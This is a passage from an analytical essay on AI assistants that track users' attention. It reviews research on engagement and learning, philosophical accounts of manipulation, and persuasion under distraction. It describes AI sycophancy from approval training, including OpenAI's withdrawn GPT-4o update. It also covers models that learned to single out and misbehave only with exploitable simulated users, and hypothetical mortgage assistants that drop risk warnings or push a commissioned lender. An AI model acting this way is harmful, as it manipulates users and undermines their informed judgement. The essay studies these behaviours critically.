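Adusumilli, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *Preference vs. Performance*, drew a more optimistic conclusion from a similar gap. They taught 37 graduate students in formats that did or didn't match the students' stated preferences, such as pictures or hands-on work. Matching made no reliable difference to test scores, but a trained model classified moments as matched or mismatched with 83% accuracy, using recordings from one of the study's two headsets. Adusumilli and colleagues recommend that educational software use people's preferences for "engagement optimization".

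Only eight students wore headsets, and four of them wore the more accurate type. About 73% of the class preferred hands-on work, so many of the matched moments may have involved movement, which the model may have detected instead of interest. Even if the model did detect engagement, the study gives little reason to optimise for it, because the students didn't learn more.

### Interesting details that get in the way

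Adding interesting material that has little to do with the point can hold people's attention without helping them understand. Psychologists call these additions seductive details. In four experiments published in 1998, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer had students read about how lightning forms. Some versions of the text included lively asides, such as accounts of people being struck. Students who read these versions recalled fewer of the main ideas and thought of fewer solutions to problems based on those ideas.

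Neither highlighting the main ideas nor stating the learning goals in advance removed the harm. The asides did the most damage at the beginning of the text and the least at the end. Harp and Mayer concluded that an aside brings the wrong subject to mind, and readers then try to organise the explanation around it. A hook usually comes just before the material it is meant to draw attention to, which on this evidence is a bad place for it.

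More interesting details can also do more harm. In 2008, Mayer and colleagues taught students how a cold virus infects the body. Some lessons included facts about the role of viruses in sex or death, and others included duller facts and health tips. Students who got the duller additions were much better at applying what they learned (d = 0.80), but the two groups remembered about the same amount. An assistant that chose the asides that best recaptured attention would tend to choose the harmful kind, and a quiz on the facts might not reveal the problem.

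Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope combined 58 studies of seductive details (interesting but irrelevant additions to a lesson) in 2020 and found that the details reduced learning by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The studies mostly added the details for every learner and didn't test what happens when an assistant uses one to regain a listener's lost attention. Someone who has stopped listening won't learn from a relevant explanation either, so a joke could be worth the distraction if it brings them back and the explanation then continues.

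Under Zhang's plan, the assistant would joke and ask unexpected questions when attention falls, and offer invitations such as "Read More" and "Explore Further" when attention is high. It would suggest stopping only to overloaded users, and only for a break. Zhang asks for surprises relevant to the task, which should avoid some of the harm. But the plan's stated measures of success are engagement, task performance and how demanding the session feels. A user could do well on all three with the assistant's help and still be unable to explain the decision the next day.

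An assistant can also get attention without adding anything irrelevant, as Szafir and Mutlu's robot did by raising its voice. In the mortgage case, the assistant could ask, "What would happen to your payment if the rate went up by two points?" The question might surprise the user as much as a joke would, and it covers the part they are about to miss.

### Feeling that you have learned

People can enjoy an explanation and overestimate how much they learned from it. In 2013, Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students one of two videos, each about a minute long, in which the same instructor gave the same explanation of why calico cats are nearly always female. In one she stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently, and in the other she hunched over her notes and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version predicted they would remember about twice as much as the other group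 predicted, but the two groups remembered similar amounts.

Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard (2019) compared polished physics lectures with classes in which students worked on problems before seeing the solutions. Students in the problem-solving classes learned more, by about half a standard deviation, but felt that they had learned less, by a similar amount. This is probably because struggling with a problem makes people aware of what they don't know, while a smooth lecture lets them follow along without finding out.

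Adusumilli and colleagues cite research in which learners' preferred styles influenced how much they expected to remember but didn't improve what they recalled.

This is a problem for any assistant that relies on ratings to decide how to explain things. A borrower may give a fluent, cheerful explanation five stars and not realize until the rate changes that they never understood it. Asking "did that make sense?" won't always help, because the borrower may believe it did.

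### When engagement and learning rise together

Effort and enjoyment don't always conflict with learning. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults to write equations for problems about fences. After each attempt, participants received the correct answer, a general explanation, an AI-written explanation of their own mistake, or a conversation with an AI tutor that guided them to the answer with questions.

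On questions like those they had practised, people who had the conversation scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who received either kind of explanation. They also found the session more interesting and less frustrating, although it took nearly twice as long. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the extra time would bring no benefit. The result shows that a longer session isn't necessarily padded, so an assistant shouldn't simply minimise session time.

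The tutor had no camera or headset and worked only from people's answers. The study tested people in the same session, so it shares the MIT comparison's weakness. Still, the extra minutes went into correcting mistakes, and participants resolved 64% of them during the conversation.

Guided hints had a similar effect in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), where people who received them sent more prompts and did better on a problem-solving task.

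Large studies of AI tutors also find that active users tend to learn more. Northcutt and colleagues tutored people for the GRE, an exam for graduate-school applicants. In 1,137 mathematics sessions, students sent more messages when the tutor replied faster. Sessions with more messages had more correct practice, and those with more correct practice had larger gains. None of these links was significant in the verbal sessions, where students wrote fewer and longer messages. Message counts may therefore be a poor measure of involvement in some subjects.

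Handshake AI funded the study by Northcutt and colleagues and ran the platform through which they recruited participants. The researchers didn't randomly vary how many messages students sent, so keener students may have both sent more messages and learned more. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), on a science tutor for British secondary schools, reports that each extra question students answered was associated with about 0.18 more marks, but similarly cautions that motivation or better access could explain both.

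These results support getting people to do more of what helps them learn, but not rewarding an assistant for the number of messages. An assistant could increase that number by giving vague answers that force the user to ask again.

### A tutor that nobody uses

The best argument for caring about engagement is that people learn nothing from an assistant they don't use. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) ran a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly assigned some grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during remedial math sessions, while other grades kept their usual lessons and software.

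Assignment to the programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from the same practice software without the AI tutor. In the second year, 96% of students messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent it nothing on two-thirds of their practice days, and messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were short answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement, more than access, limits what AI tutoring can achieve.

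In January 2026, Khan Academy made its tutor, Khanmigo, more prominent by having it open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it.

Robinson and colleagues found even lower use in two trials of an AI reading tutor for younger children. Despite scheduled sessions, nearly half of the children who worked alone never used it, and average use was about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, when the provider recommended at least 30. Adding a human helper who encouraged the children without teaching them reading increased the number of stories they read by 71% in one district and 80% in the other, but didn't improve their reading scores.

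That is another case of engagement rising without measurable learning, but it is weak evidence because the helpers added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole programme in one district and 98 in the other, probably too little to affect a reading test. The trials show that engagement can rise and still be far too low, but they don't rule out that more reading practice would help.

People with something to sell have drawn different lessons from this evidence. Sal Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, had earlier told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was a "non-event" for most students. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he prefers the figure of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated effect of taking part for a full year. That figure is legitimate, but it compares the whole programme with other lessons and software, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the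 AI tutor. Khan blames low use partly on students having to seek out the tutor, and says Khan Academy has since built Khanmigo into the practice.

*We built the AI study tool every parent wants* (Naim, 2026) describes a company's mathematics app with games, rewards and an AI assistant, which only about 10% of students used. When human tutors set the exercises, more than half of the students who received assignments completed them. Roee Naim concludes that the app lacked human involvement, and openly states a commercial interest as someone who runs a business selling human tutoring. The comparison may overstate the tutors' effect, because students who receive assignments from a tutor may differ from everyone who was offered the app.

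Low use is a problem, but reading boredom and attention would solve only a small part of it. A camera can't detect that someone is losing interest if they never open the app. The borrower in the mortgage case has already started a conversation because they have a decision to make. The assistant only needs to make sure they get the warning about rate rises before they leave, without trying to keep them longer.

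### When minutes become part of the goal

Suppose a developer has two explanations of adjustable mortgages. Explanation A takes 4 minutes and gives users an average understanding of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Explanation B includes anecdotes and a few teasers about what comes next. It takes 9 minutes and gives an average understanding of 0.7.

The developer mostly wants people to understand, but also thinks that time spent is a sign of a good product. So the system scores each explanation like this, where w is the weight on time:

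score = (1 − w) × understanding + w × minutes / 10

For A, the score is 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w, or 0.8 − 0.4w. For B, it is 0.7(1 − w) + 0.9w, or 0.7 + 0.2w. B wins when

0.7 + 0.2w > 0.8 − 0.4w

which simplifies to w > 1/6.

| Weight on time (w) | Score for A | Score for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.72 | A |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.74 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |

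At a weight of 0.2, the developer still values understanding four times as much as time, on these scales. But the system picks the worse explanation because B gains a lot on time and loses only a little on understanding. The numbers are invented, but the same thing can happen whenever time is easier to increase than understanding.

Setting w to zero doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer still has to measure understanding. If the system uses ratings instead of tests, and users rate the entertaining explanation (B) 0.85 and the plain one 0.75, B scores higher even with no weight on time. Penalising minutes creates the opposite risk, because it gives the assistant an incentive to skip the warning about rate rises, especially if nobody checks whether the user already knew about them.

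Attention sensors make it easier to optimise for attention instead of learning. NeuroChat updates its engagement score every second, while a developer might get one comprehension test per user, days later, if the user agrees to take it. A system that learns from its results would therefore have thousands of attention readings for each measure of understanding.

A developer can use attention readings without making attention the goal. The assistant could treat a glance away as a reason to ask a question, while its training rewards it only for how well people do on later tests. It will then learn to use eye readings if they help improve test results, and will get no reward for a hook that only brings the user's eyes back. Premise 4 can be true of a system built this way, but developers would need to run the tests and resist replacing them with something easier to measure.

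### Training on approval and return visits

Some developers have trained chatbots to keep people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-world Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Robert Irvine and colleagues, describes how Chai Research did this for an app where people chat with AI characters. Chai trained a second model on past conversations to predict which replies would keep users engaged. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, and the app showed the one with the highest predicted score.

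In tests with groups of 10,000 new users a day, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. Longer conversations may be roughly what people want from an entertainment app, but someone who wants a mortgage explained has little use for one that is 70% longer. The same method would still work on explanations, and it could use gaze or brain activity instead of conversation records.

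Training on approval avoids directly rewarding time spent, but it can reward agreement over accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the human judgements that companies use to train assistants. People were more likely to prefer a reply that matched their views, and they sometimes chose a well-written reply that agreed with them over a correct one. Assistants can learn from this to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic assistant could agree that a user has understood an explanation when they haven't.

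In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users would reward harmful behaviour, the models learned to identify them and misbehave only with them. Real people are less predictable than simulated ones, so this may happen less readily with them. But a developer who looked only at average behaviour could miss it. Sensors would also give a model more information about who responds to what.

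Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of constant flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It later acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In its account of what went wrong, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this signal and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new signal was only one of several, like a small weight on time in the calculation above. Before the release, some expert testers had said the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it.

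That November, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in the *New York Times* that return visits had also played a part in OpenAI's choice. In the company's tests, users were more likely to come back daily to the version it chose. They also reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff of a goal to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can reasonably track daily use, but staff with a target for it will find it harder to favour a shorter explanation that lets people leave satisfied.

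### What the companies say and how they earn money

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure than minutes, since a borrower who gets a clear answer in four minutes may well come back with another question. But people also return to things that entertain or flatter them, as Chai's results suggest.

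In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisers would not influence the answers and repeated that it does not optimise for time spent. The second assurance matters because each additional exchange is now another chance to show an advertisement, so a nine-minute explanation can bring in more money than a four-minute one.

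Anthropic took the opposite position on advertising the following month. In *Claude is a space to think*, it said its assistant, Claude, would remain free of advertisements, partly because they would give the company an incentive to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. It added that the most useful conversation may be a short one. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, and the announcement was also a way to distinguish itself from a competitor.

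Google's principles for LearnLM, its models tuned for teaching, are to encourage active learning, manage mental load, adapt to the learner, stimulate curiosity and help people reflect on their own learning. None mentions time spent, though "stimulate curiosity" could describe either asking a good question or teasing people to keep them in the conversation. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Google was already showing ads alongside AI answers in its search engine, and advertising brings in most of its parent company's revenue.

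Subscriptions remove some of the incentive to prolong use. When a user pays a fixed monthly fee, every extra minute of use costs the company money, so short explanations save it money. But the company still needs the user to renew, and users who can't easily judge what they have learned will probably decide by how useful the assistant feels. When a business customer pays for each word the model processes, the company earns more from longer answers.

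Users can hold the companies to these promises, but outsiders can't easily check them, because the companies don't publish all the measures they use to train and select their models. The company that decides what the assistant is for may also be different from the one that makes the model. A lender that builds a mortgage assistant on someone else's model has little interest in how long the borrower uses it, but it earns money when the borrower signs.

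## Manipulation: when a change of pace gets round a person's judgement

A lender's assistant could read a borrower's attention accurately and use the readings to get them to sign. Premise 5 rules this out by requiring the assistant's influence to leave the user's judgement intact. Manipulation usually means influence that gets round someone's judgement, and most philosophers distinguish it from force and honest argument. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so the same change of pace can be manipulation on one account and harmless on another.

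Five changes from the mortgage example show where the accounts differ. In each, the assistant reacts to camera readings without mentioning them:

1. It slows down and uses simpler words because the user looks confused.
2. It offers a break because the user looks tired.
3. It adds a cliffhanger ("there's one catch, which I'll come to") because the user looks away.
4. It drops the warning about rate rises because the user looks bored.
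5. It recommends a lender, which pays the developer a commission, just as the user's attention lapses.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it, or if it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on. The influence of a frightening picture on a cigarette packet isn't hidden, even if smokers don't know the psychology behind it, because they can guess roughly why it is there. But if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put it there so that people would drink instead, the influence would be hidden. Susser and colleagues add that the hiding must be intentional.

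Manipulators usually find a person's weaknesses and exploit them. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes both steps in its definition, but in *Online Manipulation* the only strictly necessary condition is that the influence is hidden. Targeting someone's weaknesses makes manipulation more effective and more worrying. The difference between these definitions matters for pacing, because an assistant can secretly slow down for a confused listener without exploiting any weakness.

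In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. An influencer acts manipulatively when they try to move someone's levers away from the settings the *influencer* considers ideal for that person.

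Noggle models manipulation on lying, which depends on what the speaker believes and not on what is true. A sincere advertiser therefore isn't manipulating anyone, though they may be doing something else wrong. Using means other than argument to move people towards the ideal isn't manipulation either. One of Noggle's examples is describing starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves.

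In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) considers it manipulative to influence someone's choice without "sufficiently" engaging their ability to reflect and deliberate. The further an influence falls short of this, the more manipulative it is. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend's cheerful voice or a graphic campaign against texting while driving. Sunstein lists a vivid presentation of a particular mortgage's advantages as a borderline case.

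In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes a manipulator as someone who aims to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and who disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. Klenk first called this "careless" influence, but switched to "indifferent" because manipulators often plan with great care.

*Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) sets out the later version, which doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. A system counts as manipulative if it has the function of influencing people and the goal of revealing reasons to them doesn't explain how it does so. Klenk's example is a video recommender that optimises for engagement and may offer an extremist video whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch it.

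### The five cases

| Change | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Sunstein | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down at apparent confusion | Manipulation only if the user couldn't guess why | No | No | No, if the aim is to make the point clearer |
| Offers a break | No, if the stated purpose is the real one | No | No | No, if the aim is to help the user think |
| Adds a cliffhanger | Doubtful: the device is familiar but its timing is hidden | Only if the designers think the next part doesn't deserve the attention | Mild at most | Yes, if the assistant uses whatever holds attention |
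| Drops the warning | Yes, if the designers meant it to go unnoticed | Yes, if they think it relevant | Yes, if they meant to affect the choice | Yes, if they didn't care what the user could weigh up |
| Recommends a lender during a lapse | Yes | Yes, unless they sincerely think it best for the user | Yes | Yes |

Offering a break is the easiest case, because the user knows what the assistant is offering and can refuse. It could still be manipulative, like the cigarette warning that the alcohol lobby paid for, if its real purpose were different. For example, the assistant might say "you look tired" because the developer had found that people who take breaks come back more often and see more advertisements.

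On Susser and colleagues' account, whether slowing down is manipulative depends on what the user can reasonably assume. Someone who knows that the assistant watches for confusion can work out why it has slowed down, even if they don't notice at the time, but someone who thinks the camera is on only to show the assistant a document has no way to work this out.

Whether the cliffhanger is manipulative depends on what comes next. If the "catch" is that payments can rise, the assistant is directing attention to something relevant, which Noggle would count as a kind of counselling. If the catch is trivial, the designers are making it seem more important than they believe it is.

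On Klenk's account, whether the assistant is manipulative depends on how it chose its words. "Next I'll explain how your payment could go up" gives the user a reason to keep listening. "You won't believe the next part" doesn't, but it may regain the user's attention just as well. An assistant that uses whichever line works is indifferent to reasons, even when it happens to give one.

Susser and colleagues describe a similar tactic at the ride-hailing company Uber. Drivers who tried to log off might see a message that they were only $10 away from some arbitrary total. Susser and colleagues see this as an attempt to exploit people's preoccupation with goals. Telling a borrower "You're one minute from finishing" could similarly keep them listening after they have heard what they needed.

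Recommending a lender when a borrower's attention lapses is the clearest case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues discuss a 2017 newspaper report that Facebook could identify when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure" and that advertisers could use those moments. Facebook denied offering this. Susser and colleagues argue that such a practice would clearly be manipulative because it is hidden, aimed at individuals and designed to exploit a weakness. Choosing the moment when a borrower is least likely to think about a recommendation has the same features, though only experiments can show how much inattention lowers a person's resistance.

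Noggle's account leaves a gap. A developer might sincerely believe that this lender is the best one for the user, and use the lapse to get past what the developer sees as unreasonable reluctance. On Noggle's account, that isn't manipulation, even though the user has had no real chance to consider the recommendation.

### The missing warning

If a lender's assistant drops the warning to make the loan look better, that is manipulation on all four accounts. Users can't tell that the warning is missing, and they would normally expect an explanation of adjustable loans to mention that payments can go up. Noggle's examples include charity appeals that don't mention how much of the money goes on overheads such as large salaries. Sunstein's include an advertisement for an expensive credit card that emphasises the low "teaser rate". In the mortgage case, the user hears about the attractive opening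 rate but not the risk, so can't weigh one against the other.

Suppose instead that the designers only wanted to save people time, and wrongly assumed that anyone who looked bored already knew about rate rises. They didn't mean to hide anything, lead the user astray or influence the choice of loan. Susser and colleagues, Noggle and Sunstein all require some kind of intention, so this isn't manipulation on their accounts. It might be on Klenk's, because the assistant shortens the explanation to keep the user content, whether or not they have reason to be.

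Either way, the user signs without knowing that the payments can rise. An honest mistake can leave someone's judgement as badly informed as a trick would, so avoiding manipulation isn't enough to satisfy Premise 5. If the user didn't already know about the risk, dropping the warning fails the premise, whatever the designers intended.

### Four marks for AI systems

Intentions are hard to find in a system that learned its behaviour from training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore describe possible manipulation by AI using four marks:

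- **Incentive:** influencing people in a certain way would improve the system's results on whatever its training rewards.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning to have that influence.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which builds on these marks, explains that "intent" separates a systematic pattern from something that happens by chance. Intent in this sense doesn't require a humanlike mind. If an assistant dropped the warning at random, that would look like a fault, but dropping it mainly for borrowers likely to back out on hearing it would suggest intent, even if nobody at the company had planned it.

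An assistant rewarded in training for signed loans would have an incentive to drop the warning, and the user couldn't easily tell that it had. Harm is harder to establish at the time, because a borrower whose rate never rises may lose nothing, even though they took a risk they didn't know about.

A system can have an incentive to change people without being manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises, where the purpose is to influence the student. They also treat influence as closer to persuasion when people are aware of it and accept it.

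Covertness doesn't settle whether something is manipulation either. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts that more covertness will on average mean more manipulation, but warns that it can mislead in particular cases. Suppose an assistant is rewarded in training for users' later test scores, and silently slows down when they are confused. It could have an incentive, intent and covertness, with harm the only element of manipulation missing.

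### Covert help

The accounts disagree most sharply about whether an assistant may secretly influence people for their own good. Susser and colleagues discuss someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If friends openly parade martinis in front of them, this isn't manipulation, because the person knows what the friends are doing and can take it into account. But if other friends secretly share articles about alcohol and weight gain, and the person decides not to drink, the person has been manipulated, even though they agree that they shouldn't be drinking.

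Suppose the assistant detects that the user's attention is drifting during the warning about rate rises. It slows down and lowers its voice so that the risk sounds serious. The user picks the fixed loan, which suits them, and never realises why the warning affected them so strongly.

On Susser and colleagues' account, this is manipulation if the user couldn't have guessed what the assistant was doing. On Noggle's, it isn't manipulation as long as the designers think the risk is as serious as the voice makes it sound. On Klenk's, it depends on whether the assistant chose that voice to help the user notice a real reason or because it changes which loan people choose.

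For Sunstein, the good result doesn't settle whether the assistant manipulated the borrower. A person can be glad to own a car that a salesman manipulated them into buying. But Sunstein finds manipulation most objectionable when the manipulator is self-interested and bypasses people's deliberation. An assistant that gets a borrower to think about a real risk for the borrower's own sake isn't self-interested and doesn't bypass deliberation. A later essay, *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), argues for separating the question of what manipulation is from the question of when it may be justified.

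Even people who think covert help can be justified usually have reason to prefer an open alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, considers a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. His manipulation may be right overall, but helping her without it would still have been better. The assistant can nearly always be open, for example by saying, "This part matters, because your payment could go up." If that works about as well as secretly lowering its voice, the assistant has little reason to rely on its voice alone.

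A practical condition is that the assistant must not hide its aim, since requiring it to announce every pause would be unreasonable. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective that is hidden from them. By that definition, users who know that the assistant adjusts its delivery to help them understand can leave the individual adjustments to it, much as a patient needn't approve each of a doctor's questions.

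But openness about the aim doesn't make every influence acceptable. Klenk describes a marketing expert, about to turn 30, who starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows why they have appeared and tries to ignore them, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also points out that if manipulation had to be hidden, a car salesman's ploy would stop being manipulation as soon as the customer saw through it, so whether the salesman was manipulating would depend on how alert the customer was.

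Susser and colleagues explain open pressure differently. When people know that someone is tempting them or making them feel guilty, they are coerced if they can't resist, and they have acted on bad reasons if they could resist but don't. Susser and colleagues also call a strategy a "manipulative practice" if a reasonable person would expect it to manipulate people, whether or not a particular attempt succeeds.

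A cliffhanger can keep someone listening even when they know what it is for, and so can an assistant that asks "are you still with me?" every time the user looks away. Nagging is open, but many philosophers count it as manipulation because it wears people down. Telling users about such tactics helps, but users also need a way to switch them off.

### The comparison with good teachers

Good teachers watch their students' faces, slow down when they see frowns and use suspense to regain the class's attention. They rarely announce any of this, and few people would call it wrong. One argument is that an assistant that does the same things for the same purpose should also be allowed to do them unannounced.

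At best, this argument supports slowing down, offering a break and using some cliffhangers. It doesn't support skipping important information when someone looks bored, since a good driving instructor would still explain braking distances. Nor does it support selling a loan to someone who has stopped listening, which a good teacher wouldn't do. A mortgage assistant may also be more like a broker than a teacher, and people are rightly more cautious about a broker's methods.

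Something teachers do can still be manipulation. Klenk's account counts parents as manipulative when they use whatever gets a small child to act, regardless of whether it helps the child see why, though Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her better career options. If these cases are acceptable, it is because of the child's age or the benefit to the student. An adult choosing a mortgage can understand the reasons and hasn't asked anyone to make the decision for them.

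The comparison also equates "unannounced" with "hidden". Students know that teachers can see them, and have a fair idea of what a teacher notices. If a student frowns and the teacher goes back over the last point, the student can usually guess why. Most people can't yet predict as reliably what an assistant can detect in their faces or how it will respond. They may learn to in time, which would make unannounced pacing less hidden.

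A teacher who overuses suspense affects a few dozen students at a time, and most of those students have other teachers. The same habit in a popular assistant could affect millions of people. Its developer could also compare thousands of hooks to find out which work on whom. Susser and colleagues give this kind of reach as one reason to worry more about manipulation online. Wide reach also spreads good explanations, and it doesn't make a harmless pause manipulative. But developers should take more care than a teacher, because an assistant can repeat the same mistake with many more people.

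A headset can measure electrical activity in a student's brain, which a teacher can't see and the student can't disguise by looking interested. Susser and colleagues argue that digital surveillance makes people's weaknesses easier to find, and that interfaces which adapt to each user make them easier to exploit. Present detectors are poor at recognising boredom, so for now they are not much use for finding the moment when a particular person is less careful. But a lender doesn't need to be right about each borrower, and a detector slightly better than chance could still get more people to sign over a million conversations.

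Teachers have mixed motives too. A private tutor who charges by the hour earns more by explaining slowly, and a lecturer may want good ratings. But students usually know who is paying the teacher and can take that into account when judging the advice. An assistant's behaviour may reflect the goals of the company that trained the model, the lender that deployed it, or both, and the user may not know about either. Training can also produce manipulation that nobody intended, as it did when Williams, Carroll and colleagues rewarded models for users' approval. Klenk's functional account covers such cases because it applies to what the system does, even if everyone involved meant well.

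In a classroom, students can read the teacher too. A student can see the teacher notice a yawn, glance at the clock or hesitate before leaving something out, and can then object ("wait, what was that about rates?"). An assistant's voice needn't change when it detects a lapse in attention or drops a paragraph, and its friendly "mhmm" doesn't reveal what the camera has recorded.

Skilled salespeople can hide their reactions too, and an assistant could be easier to read than a teacher. It could say, "You looked puzzled, so I went back a step," or keep a list of everything it had shortened. The user could then correct a wrong guess, which matters more when the detector is often wrong.

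Of these differences, the hidden aim and the one-way reading weaken the comparison most, because they remove what lets a student judge a teacher's influence. Developers can address both. If they do, the comparison supports unannounced pauses and simpler wording, but not dropping the warning, because a teacher who left it out when talking to a borrower would also be at fault.

### Can any pace be neutral?

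An assistant has to speak at some speed, and any speed will influence the listener. The warning about rate rises may sound routine if the assistant reads it quickly and alarming if it reads it slowly. Even an assistant with no camera has a default speed that someone chose. A defender of adaptive pacing could argue that because no pace is neutral, choosing one for its effect can't be manipulation.

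Defenders of nudges, small changes in how people encounter a choice, make the same argument. A doctor has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and even a doctor who gives both must put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry answers with an example set in a crowded subway car. Jones, on his way to a job interview, can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse him when he deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

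An assistant can't avoid influencing how seriously a borrower takes the warning, but it doesn't have to rush through it just because hurried borrowers sign more often. Sunstein similarly accepts that anyone who describes a risk has to frame it somehow, but denies that framing is the same as manipulation.

The argument from neutrality does answer one objection to adaptive pacing, that the assistant should leave people alone by using the same pace for everyone. A fixed pace that loses half its listeners also affects their decisions, and a developer who could have helped them and chose not to hasn't stayed neutral. A fixed pace can also be manipulative, as when a radio advertisement for a loan lingers on the offer and rushes through the conditions, without using any information about who is listening.

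Unlike a fixed pace, adaptive pacing can target a particular person at a particular moment, whether the developer uses it to help or to sell. Susser and colleagues note that most nudges are the same for everyone, and they worry more about what Karen Yeung calls "hypernudging", which adjusts to each individual.

Developers therefore need a standard other than neutrality. Klenk suggests comparing the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen if its aim were to reveal reasons to the user. Suppose borrowers understand the warning better when the assistant reads it slowly, but fewer of them then sign. An assistant built to explain loans would still read it slowly, while one trained to get signatures would learn to rush it.

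## Persuasion: what knowing a listener's attention would make possible

Experiments can test whether rushing the warning would get more borrowers to sign. Psychologists have studied how distraction and speaking speed affect persuasion since the 1960s, and researchers have recently measured how well AI models change people's minds. If people are easier to persuade when their attention lapses, Premise 5 is harder to defend, because an assistant that can detect lapses could choose those moments to persuade them.

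### Careful listening and shortcuts

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, developed in the 1980s, is probably the best-known theory of how attention affects persuasion. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about what a message says. People do this when they can and have a reason to. When they are distracted, tired or uninterested, they rely more on cues, such as how confident the speaker sounds or how many arguments there are. Most listening falls between these two extremes.

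To find out how carefully people are listening, researchers give some of them strong arguments for a proposal and others weak ones. Careful listeners should find the strong arguments much more convincing, while inattentive listeners should respond to both in much the same way. The difference in attitude between those who heard strong arguments and those who heard weak ones therefore measures how carefully people listened. It also roughly measures what Premise 5 is meant to protect, since a borrower who can't tell a good reason from a bad one can't properly judge the loan.

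Cues can also influence careful listeners. In experiments reported in *Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (2019), a confident voice directly swayed people who weren't thinking hard. For those who were thinking hard, it made their thoughts about the message more favourable, and those thoughts then affected their attitudes.

Psychologists still argue about the model. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* reports that a 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed its main prediction. But critics find the model hard to refute, because the same feature of a message can count as a cue, an argument or a source of bias, depending on how hard the listener is thinking. In a rival theory, the unimodel, a single process handles both easy and difficult information. Kerr, Schultz and colleagues question the model's relevance to advertising after a replication analysis in *Does Traditional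 Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World*. The dispute has limited bearing on pacing, because under either theory a distracted listener will depend more on whatever is easiest to take in.

### Distraction

In 1964, Leon Festinger and Nathan Maccoby had fraternity members listen to a speech attacking fraternities. Some watched the speaker while they listened, and others watched an unrelated, amusing film. Those who watched the film tended to be more persuaded. Festinger and Maccoby suggested that people who disagree with a speaker silently argue back, and that the film had interfered with their doing so.

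Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested the idea more closely in 1976. Students heard arguments about tuition fees while noting where an X flashed on a screen, up to 20 times a minute. The more distracted they were, the more they agreed with weak arguments and the less they agreed with strong ones. Distraction seems to disrupt whatever the listener would otherwise have thought, whether an objection or a reason to agree.

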